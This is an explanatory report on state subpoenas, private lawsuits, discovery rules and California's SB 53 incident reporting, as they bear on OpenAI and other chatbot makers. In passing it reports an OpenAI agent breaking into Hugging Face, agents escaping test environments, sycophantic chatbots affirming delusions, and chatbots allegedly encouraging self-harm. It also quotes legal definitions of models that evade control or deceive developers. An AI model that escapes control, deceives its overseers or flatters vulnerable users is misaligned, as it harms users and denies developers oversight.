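The document's formal title is "subpoena duces tecum", a Latin term for an order to bring documents. Alabama also used it to demand written answers, including the name of every employee involved in the test, which would let the office know whom to question.

A subpoena can require a company to preserve evidence from the moment the company receives it. Alabama ordered OpenAI not to destroy anything relevant and to report any loss immediately. Software companies often delete logs on a schedule to save storage, so without such an order, a record of what an agent did in July might be deleted before lawyers agree on who may see it.

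Alabama requests page images, but it requires companies to supply spreadsheets and common databases in their original form. If a database uses the company's own software, the company must also provide any keys and instructions investigators need to read it. Transcripts that OpenAI stores in a database should therefore arrive in a searchable form.

The deadline was September 14, 25 days after the date on the subpoena. OpenAI could hardly have collected every document about the break-in by then. A broad demand with a short deadline usually leads to negotiation. The company's lawyers offer to search certain employees' files for keywords and deliver the results in batches, and the attorney general's office accepts less than it asked for to get some records sooner. It might settle for the transcripts of one model and the messages of a dozen managers. These talks are private, so outsiders can't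 tell which records the office agreed to do without.

If talks fail, the attorney general can ask a state court to order the company to comply, and the company can ask the court to cancel or narrow the demand. Some companies challenge state demands in federal court. As with FTC demands, a company that refuses to comply usually risks punishment for contempt only after it disobeys a judge's order.

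Alabama's subpoena requires OpenAI to submit, with its answers, a list of people who could testify that the search was complete and the documents are genuine. This shows that the state's lawyers were already thinking about a trial. Courts normally want a witness to vouch for a document before a jury sees it, and getting the names early saves the state from arguing about authenticity later.

An investigation can end in a settlement, in which the company typically pays money and promises changes without admitting that it broke the law. The attorney general's office can also sue or drop the investigation, and it usually has no duty to announce that it has dropped one.

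### What stays confidential

State rules vary, but an attorney general's office normally keeps a company's answers confidential while it investigates. Many public-records laws exempt investigative files, and trade secrets usually stay protected after the case closes. Offices can share material under confidentiality agreements, which makes joint investigations possible. Kansas officials said their office uses multistate meetings and joint investigations to decide on its priorities, according to *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, an account of their talk by the law firm Kelley Drye.

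Evidence usually becomes public when the state sues and quotes it in the complaint, or later when it is used as an exhibit at trial. A judge can still let the state black out passages that the company considers confidential.

Attorneys general also differ in how openly they share their questions. Alabama put its whole subpoena online, so anyone can see what OpenAI has to produce. The public learned about New York's June subpoena from an unnamed source and from documents that The Wall Street Journal had seen. When the text is public, researchers and journalists can see what the state failed to ask and later compare a settlement with the original questions.

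### The multistate subpoena of June 2026

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the subpoena on OpenAI on June 12. Its subjects included advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, and internal company policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). OpenAI had filed confidentially for a share sale a few days earlier (Alexandru Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). The company told Bloomberg Government that it was cooperating and took the attorneys general's concerns seriously.

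Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) described the subpoena as a step to gather information, not a formal accusation. The subpoena covers many of the same subjects as the FTC's companion-chatbot orders from the previous September, but the states can use the answers directly in a case against OpenAI.

*OpenAI Faces Multistate Regulatory Probe and Florida Lawsuit* adds sycophancy to the list. A sycophantic model tends to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. This can be harmless, as when a chatbot praises a mediocre poem, but it is dangerous when the chatbot agrees with a user who believes that relatives are poisoning the food, or tells a user that their plan to stop taking medication is brave.

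Compulsory process is well suited to investigating sycophancy because the decisive evidence is inside the company. Outside researchers can measure how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong, but they cannot see whether the company noticed the problem before release or why it released the model anyway. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly, so a company may have to choose between a more honest model and a better-liked one. If OpenAI compared two versions and found that users returned more often to the more flattering one, the results and the internal discussion of them would show how it made that choice. A state could use these records to argue that OpenAI knew about a risk and accepted it for commercial reasons. The same records could help OpenAI if they show that staff found the problem and fixed it even though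 doing so reduced usage.

The request for health data addresses a gap in federal law. The main federal health-privacy rules apply to doctors, hospitals, insurers and companies that work for them, but generally not when someone describes symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot. State consumer law may therefore provide the main protection. The attorneys general would want to know how long OpenAI keeps such conversations, who can read them, and whether they influence advertising.

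Almost six months later, the coalition does not appear to have published any findings. It's unclear how much OpenAI has handed over.

### California's subpoena

In August, California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, then served an investigative subpoena on September 29. According to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the investigation covers "incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI" and its models, so it isn't limited to that break-in.

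One advantage California has over Alabama is that OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the company can hardly argue that California's courts lack jurisdiction over it. A company based elsewhere might try that argument against a distant state.

California may also have benefited from acting later. Alabama wrote its subpoena six days before OpenAI released its technical report and before the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues appeared. California's lawyers could read both first. They knew about the monitoring alert of June 27, so they could ask for the alert, the messages about it and the names of everyone who read them, whereas Alabama had to ask for everything. They could also ask about events after July 13, which OpenAI had excluded from the outside investigation.

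California risked losing evidence by waiting ten weeks after OpenAI's public admission on July 21 to issue its subpoena. But OpenAI probably had to preserve the relevant files anyway, because Alabama had ordered it to and because any large company in its position would expect lawsuits.

By early December, California had apparently published no conclusions from the investigation.

### The October lawsuits

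On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each state filed its own case in its own courts under its own consumer law (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), although headlines described a group action. OpenAI therefore has to defend itself before eight judges. The states also take a risk, since an early loss in one court could encourage judges elsewhere to dismiss similar claims.

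Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has built-in protections for teenagers, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average doesn't address the states' main concern, because a small number of teenagers could talk to the chatbot for hours each night without raising it much.

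Of the cases described in detail, Arkansas's is the most ambitious. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) summarizes the state's 73-page complaint against eight OpenAI companies, which relies on its deceptive practices act and a law on children's and teenagers' online privacy. Arkansas seeks $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 100,000 users as a separate violation, the basic penalty would be $1 billion, but if it counted each misleading advertisement once, OpenAI might owe less than its legal fees.

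Arkansas also cites the Hugging Face break-in and asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. It wants a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. Monitors with access to the test environments could learn more about current risks than investigators can from old documents. But Arkansas, like the FTC, would find it hard to tie internal tests to consumer injury, so a judge will probably be reluctant to grant such an order under a consumer law.

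### What the lawsuits rest on

Much of the reported evidence is public. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by parents. One set of parents alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their child to commit suicide, and another that it told their son a combination of drugs was safe, after which he died. When Bird announced the case, she quoted remarks that Altman had made to Politico. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading advertising, which is public. Arkansas's allegations about runaway agents concern events that OpenAI itself had disclosed.

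No allegation reported so far appears to rest on OpenAI's answers to the June subpoena. The states may still have obtained something from it, because a state may have to file under seal any passages that rely on confidential records. But it seems the eight offices could have brought these suits without any internal documents.

Florida's case is a clearer test because the state sued 11 days before New York served the multistate subpoena. Its complaint, which runs to more than 80 pages and ten counts, accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida can't have learned about those warnings from answers to the June subpoena, but it could have learned about them from former employees, journalists, other lawsuits or its own inquiries.

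The complaint also uses chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. User conversations are unusual among internal safety records because the company doesn't hold the only copy. Police can often recover them from a suspect's phone or account, and bereaved parents may find them on a child's laptop. This helps explain why chatbot lawsuits have advanced so quickly with little compelled disclosure.

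A user's conversations can establish what ChatGPT wrote to that person, but not how many other people received similar answers or whether anyone at OpenAI knew. Arkansas alleges that the company knew of serious risks while it advertised the product as safe, and a court will expect evidence for that. OpenAI's system cards provide some, since they list known risks. For the rest, the states need test results, complaints and staff messages. Now that they have sued, they can also demand these through discovery, and OpenAI can demand evidence from them.

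### Fifty possible investigators

States can move quickly. Alabama issued its subpoena 30 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC sent its civil investigative demands 85 days after the admission, even though it had opened its investigation before the incident became public. But states that act quickly may not get answers quickly. Their case against Meta began in 2023 and was settled only in August 2026, after a trial had started.

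That settlement also shows why companies take state demands seriously. Levy says it is worth $18 billion and covers claims by nearly every state. Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on both platforms and promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

Because state attorneys general act independently, an investigation can continue even if the FTC or any one state loses interest. A state doesn't need to be large to go first. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character Technologies as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Technical skill limits states more than size does, because few of their offices employ people who could read 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and recognize which decisions mattered.

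Politics influences who investigates. Most states elect their attorneys general, and many later run for governor or senator. The eight states sued 20 days before the November elections, and Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted that all of their attorneys general except Arizona's were Republicans. But the evidence for a purely partisan campaign is weak. Neither party holds 42 attorney general's offices, so the June coalition of 42 must have included both, and Democrats lead the New York and California offices.

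The choice of target is a more serious problem. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that policy should cover the whole industry, "not just one company", and the objection has some merit. Other developers' agents have also escaped their test environments, but the states' main demands of 2026 went to OpenAI. The Kansas officials said that patterns in consumer complaints can trigger an investigation. That method will draw the most attention to the company with the most users, and ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to the lawsuits. A developer with few customers and a dangerous internal model would generate almost no complaints.

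Duplicate demands burden companies. The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day as the eight lawsuits, as Curi noted, and OpenAI was already dealing with New York, Alabama and California. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on a blog that tracks AI litigation, counts around 80 injury and state lawsuits against the company. The engineers who understand an incident may have to explain it to several sets of lawyers instead of preventing the next one. A coalition reduces that burden, because one subpoena can serve dozens of states. Some overlap is also useful, since offices that compare a company's answers can catch it giving different accounts of the same event.

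The most damaging objection is that the findings may never be published. None of the 2026 investigations of OpenAI described here seems to have produced a public report, and state officials usually have no duty to write one. A settlement can even reduce what the public learns, because it avoids a trial where the documents would have become exhibits. Attorneys general can prevent this by requiring publication as part of the settlement. In their 1998 settlement with 46 states, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to put internal documents on public websites. The states suing OpenAI could likewise ask it to publish its test results and its staff's warnings about teenagers.

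## What does discovery in lawsuits bring out, and who gets to see it?

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 can demand its internal records through discovery. Private plaintiffs, many of whom sued earlier, have the same right. They include parents whose children died by suicide, newspapers that accuse OpenAI of copying their articles, and survivors of a school shooting in Canada.

Discovery can produce far more raw material than AI companies publish. In the copyright litigation, a judge has ordered OpenAI to hand over about 108 million ChatGPT conversations and parts of its president's journal. But most of what discovery produces goes only to the opposing lawyers and their experts. The public normally sees a document only if someone files it openly in court, a judge unseals it, or lawyers show it to a jury.

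### Getting past dismissal

A plaintiff starts a lawsuit by filing a complaint, which describes what the defendant allegedly did and which laws that would break. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. Some judges let discovery begin while they consider the motion and others pause it, but a suit that fails at this stage usually ends before the company has handed over much information.

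The first important test for chatbots was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a main point of the ruling was that the law may treat Character.AI as a product. That helps plaintiffs obtain safety records, because a product liability case can depend on whether the company chose a dangerous design when a safer one was available. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) warns that companies may face extensive discovery into their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even in cases they eventually win.

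### Preserving evidence

A company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. This duty can conflict with users' wishes, as it did in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case filed in December 2023.

In January 2025 the Times and other newspapers complained that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT conversations that might contain copies of their articles. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the conversations that users wanted to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order, so Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve and separate all the conversation logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy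 laws required it to delete.

The order surprised many people who expected their deleted conversations to disappear. The court stopped requiring OpenAI to save newly deleted conversations in late September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

The penalty for losing evidence depends largely on intent. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can act if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence and nobody can recover it from another source. If the loss hurt the other side, the judge can order a remedy, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to assume the lost files were unfavorable, or decide the whole case against the party, only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A developer that forgot to switch off a deletion schedule therefore risks much less than one that wiped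 its logs on purpose, and outsiders may struggle to prove which happened.

### Twenty million conversations

Each side's lawyers send the other side written questions and requests for documents, usually without involving the judge. In federal court, a company must produce what is relevant to any claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To decide what is proportional, a judge considers factors such as the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the burden of the search and which side has access to the information. The last factor favors people who sue AI developers.

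The newspapers' case shows how hard it can be to apply these tests to chatbot logs. In May 2024 the newspapers requested the logs related to their articles. OpenAI replied that it stored old conversations in a compressed form that nobody could readily search, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The newspapers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

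OpenAI then offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, but the newspapers wanted the whole sample. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million conversations after removing details that identified users.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that by the newspapers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to involve their articles. The rest belonged to people with no part in the lawsuit, who might have asked ChatGPT about their immigration status or for help with a letter to a partner. In a letter to the judge, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the News Plaintiffs dismissed the privacy objection as a pretext for withholding evidence.

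Wang agreed that the users' privacy concerns were "sincere", as OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) acknowledged, but did not change the order. The court relied on three safeguards: a sample much smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision, writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found that ChatGPT users were in a different position because they had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026).

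Removing names does little to protect the privacy of someone who has told ChatGPT about their job, their town and a rare illness. The protective order probably protects them more.

The judges accepted that conversations without copied articles could still be relevant, because OpenAI's defense depends partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. A similar argument could help in safety cases, because a large random sample can show how common a dangerous reply is. A type of reply that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 200 times in a sample of 20 million. Protective orders usually restrict evidence to the case that produced it, so bereaved families would have to request their own sample rather than use the newspapers' copy, and overcome the same privacy objection.

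In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the journal extracts and another 88 million logs from before it had installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Such logs show how the product behaved without the filter. In a case about self-harm, lawyers could likewise compare conversations from before and after a company added a safeguard.

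### Questioning the company under oath

In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. A company must also choose someone to speak for it on subjects the other side lists in advance. That person has to prepare, and can't answer "I don't know" if colleagues could have supplied the information.

The newspapers questioned one such OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, twice. The court ordered the second session because Monaco had been unprepared and OpenAI had obstructed the first, according to the newspapers' motion, quoted in *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The newspapers allege that the second session showed that OpenAI could search its training data and logs for their articles after all, and that it had hidden this for two years. In July 2026 they asked the judge to penalize the company (O'Brien and Noveck,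 *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

If the newspapers are right, an inaccurate technical claim led the two sides to spend much of 2025 negotiating over samples. Outsiders had little chance of checking the claim because they don't know how OpenAI stores its data. This problem is common in discovery from technology companies, which describe their own systems to people who can't inspect them. Repeated questioning under oath is one of the few remedies.

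Companies can withhold some records from discovery, mainly confidential legal advice. In February 2026 a federal judge set aside an order that would have made OpenAI's in-house lawyers share their messages about deleted training datasets (Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says*).

### Who can read the evidence

Before the companies hand over sensitive documents, the two sides usually agree on a protective order and the judge signs it. The company can then mark a document "confidential" or, for the most sensitive material, "attorneys' eyes only". Companies tend to apply these labels broadly, since the other side rarely has time to challenge each one. After the case ends, the lawyers who received the documents usually have to return or destroy them.

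The public has no general right to see documents that the two sides only exchange with each other. But American courts presume that their own records are open, including documents that lawyers file. In the federal courts of California, anyone who wants to seal a document filed with a motion about the merits of the case must give compelling reasons. Good cause is enough if the document was filed in a minor dispute about discovery. An email could therefore stay secret when it is filed in an argument about search terms, then become public when a plaintiff files it to show why the case should go to trial.

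| What happens to the record | Who can normally read it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives it to the other side | The lawyers and their experts, within the limits of the protective order | The 20 million ChatGPT conversations |
| A party files it under seal | The same people, the judge and court staff | Adam Raine's full conversations with ChatGPT |
| A party files it openly, or a judge unseals it | Anyone | Internal Meta research on addiction |
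| Lawyers show it at trial | The jury and anyone in the courtroom | Meta executives' messages about attracting teenagers |
| The case settles first | Usually nobody new | Any records that Character Technologies produced in the Garcia case |

A court applied the stricter test to OpenAI on December 3, 2026. Survivors of a mass shooting and the government of British Columbia are among those suing the company for negligence. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the shooter opened another one.

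On December 8, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, except for exchanges about explosives and other weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI and Altman had wanted to keep all of the conversations secret. The company had cited the police investigation and the province's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province wanted the conversations made public. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT.

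The plaintiffs had asked Judge Corley to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because ChatGPT's replies to a user who claimed to be a troubled minor are central to the case. The judge also gave weight to press coverage that had already made many of the conversations public. Leaks to journalists can therefore make it harder for a company to keep the rest of a record sealed.

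Other judges don't have to follow Corley's ruling. The plaintiffs still need staff messages and depositions to find out why OpenAI's staff banned the account but didn't call the police, because the conversations won't show that.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). Under strict products liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them.

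Adam Raine's parents could quote ChatGPT's replies at length in their complaint because they had found the conversations on his phone. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet the conversations continued.

If these counts are accurate, OpenAI's software detected the danger repeatedly. The counts don't show whether any employee saw the flags or whether OpenAI had considered ending such conversations automatically. The Raines also allege that the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. As with the rejected safeguards the FTC asked about, the internal records of that choice could be some of the most important evidence in the case.

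OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its reply to the complaint, it argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company filed the full conversations under seal. Protecting a dead teenager's private messages is reasonable, but readers have only the passages each side selected and can't judge how representative they are.

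Companies can also use discovery to request information from bereaved families who sue them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this harassment. OpenAI could argue that friends and relatives might know of other causes of Adam's distress, and courts allow intrusive questions when the cause of a death is in dispute. But the prospect of such questions probably deters some families from suing. The Raines' own requests to OpenAI don't appear to be public, since parties normally file discovery requests only when they disagree about them. Their claims suggest they would want the safety tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and the discussions before its release.

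In February 2026 a judge combined the case with 11 others under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that the Raines opposed this and OpenAI supported it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a new judge could take charge. During the pause, lawyers still had to discuss their existing discovery disputes but could not ask the court to settle them.

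The lawyers who asked to join the cases expected terabytes of data and many depositions, which few families could handle alone. Now that the cases are joined, an engineer can testify once instead of a dozen times, and lawyers can compare conversations across cases to see whether ChatGPT made similar mistakes with different users. But joining the cases also causes delay for the Raines, who sued first and now have to fit into a schedule for a growing group.

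By July 2026 there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed a leadership team for the plaintiffs and warned its members to cooperate (MLex 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October and expected them to join the others. The court does not appear to have set a trial date.

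### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. After a favorable ruling in May 2025, she seemed well placed to become the first parent to take a chatbot maker to trial.

A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that all the defendants had agreed to settle. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported for CNN. The filings did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026)). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen it for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April, and the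 case does not seem to have reopened.

The passages from Sewell's conversations that Garcia quoted in her complaint remain public. The settlement prevented a trial, where lawyers could have shown a jury how Character tested its chatbots on teenagers, whether employees had raised concerns and what Google knew about the risks. Garcia's lawyers may have received some records on these subjects in the seven months after the ruling, but a protective order would normally stop them from sharing anything marked confidential. The settlement also prevented an appeals court from deciding in this case whether a chatbot is a product, so the question remains open for future lawsuits.

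A parent can have good reasons to accept such an offer. Settling provides compensation and avoids a public argument about whether anything else contributed to the child's death. A private lawyer's duty is to the client, so if the client wants to settle, the lawyer can't hold out for a trial just because the public would learn more from it.

Some states restrict this kind of secrecy. A 1990 Florida law makes any part of an agreement that conceals a "public hazard", which can include a dangerous product, unenforceable, and it lets news organizations challenge such agreements. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a public hazard, and a challenger would first need reason to believe that a settlement hides one.

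### What the Meta cases made public

Litigation against social-media companies is several years ahead of the chatbot cases. In 2022, a federal court in Oakland combined the first suits about harm to young people. The group has since grown to thousands of claims by families, school districts, Native American tribes and attorneys general, according to Crowell's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*.

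In November 2025 the public gained access to a brief full of quotations from Meta's internal documents. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) published highlights, including a 2018 survey in which company researchers found that 58% of 20,000 American Facebook users had some level of social-media addiction (55% mild, 3.1% severe). One researcher wrote that the product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology" to make people spend more time on it.

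In 2019, Justin Cheng and two Facebook colleagues published *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, which used a survey of 20,000 American users to estimate that at most 3.1% had a serious problem. The matching figures suggest that the 55% figure revealed in the lawsuit came from the same survey. If so, Meta had published only the lower figure. The company could fairly reply that a mild score on a questionnaire is not a medical addiction, but outside researchers could not discuss that question until they knew that the 55% figure existed.

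Unsealed documents usually reach the public through lawyers trying to win a case, and campaigners then choose the most striking lines. A single researcher's message may not reflect what the company concluded. The documents are much better evidence of what Meta's employees believed, and what they told executives and when, than of whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed. Settling that question would require careful studies of cause and effect. WCBM's *Landmark teen social media addiction trial unfolds as filings go public* (2026) describes another brief in which internal data on suicide-related content contrasted with Instagram's public safety commitments.

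In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a woman $6 million, after lawyers showed it documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described their efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the platform (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child-safety case (TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026)). TikTok and Snap were also defendants in Los Angeles but settled shortly before the trial (Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026)), so their executives avoided similar scrutiny there.

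The states' own trial against Meta began on August 18 and was supposed to last until October, but the parties announced their settlement on August 26. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child-safety leader, had already testified, but the jury heard only a small part of the planned evidence. The $18 billion that Levy reported is close to the maximum Meta could pay. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed amount at $12 billion, with most of the rest depending on whether rival platforms accept similar rules.

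The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data, systems and internal documents. That is more access than most plaintiffs get, and it covers current products instead of old ones. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents would therefore be unlikely to see the data and judge the platform's safety for themselves.

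### Injury, delay and settlement

Private lawsuits can start only after someone has suffered harm, which normally rules out a suit over a model that no customer has used. The Hugging Face break-in is an exception, because an internal model harmed another company. Hugging Face could in principle sue OpenAI and request the full logs, but it has not announced a lawsuit, and it has commercial reasons to avoid one because it works with AI developers.

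The evidence also arrives late. The public learned the full results of Meta's 2018 survey seven years after the company did. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, no jury has heard their case. As with the FTC's study, the records will describe outdated models by the time the public reads them, but they can still establish who was responsible for a death. Jennifer King of Stanford expects the Meta settlement to speed things up. She told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers won't have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy".

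Settlement is a smaller obstacle to disclosure when many people are suing. TikTok and Snap avoided one trial by settling, but Meta's documents still became public because other plaintiffs continued. The August settlement likewise left thousands of suits by individuals and school districts in place (EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026)). Character Technologies could end five early cases at once, although Kentucky's suit against it shows that a state may still seek the same records. OpenAI would find this much harder and more expensive because it faces dozens of families in San Francisco, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs and nine states. A single judge or jury could be enough to make its internal test results public.

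## Which safety incidents must developers report without being asked?

Incident-reporting laws require a company to report a safety problem itself, whereas subpoenas and lawsuits normally start after someone outside the company has learned of one. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for developers of the most advanced AI models, but only California's was in force in 2026.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". State officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was not one. In October 2026 the White House told developers to disclose a much wider range of incidents immediately, but it appears to have no direct way to punish a company that doesn't report them.

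### Who must report in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

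SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally, and only they face civil penalties under the law. A start-up with little revenue that trained a huge model with investors' money would therefore have to report a deadly incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

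### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
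- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. SB 53 then lists four types of critical safety incident.

| Type of incident | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Stolen or altered model | Someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury |
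| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The developer of a leading model would have to tell the state about a theft of the model's weights only if the theft led to a death or an injury. By then a warning would be much less useful. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late changes to the bill limited some incident types to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

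SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". The phrase probably doesn't cover the suicides in the lawsuits against OpenAI, because ChatGPT was talking to users in the ordinary way and OpenAI could have changed or withdrawn it at any time.

### What the state receives, and who can read it

The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to.

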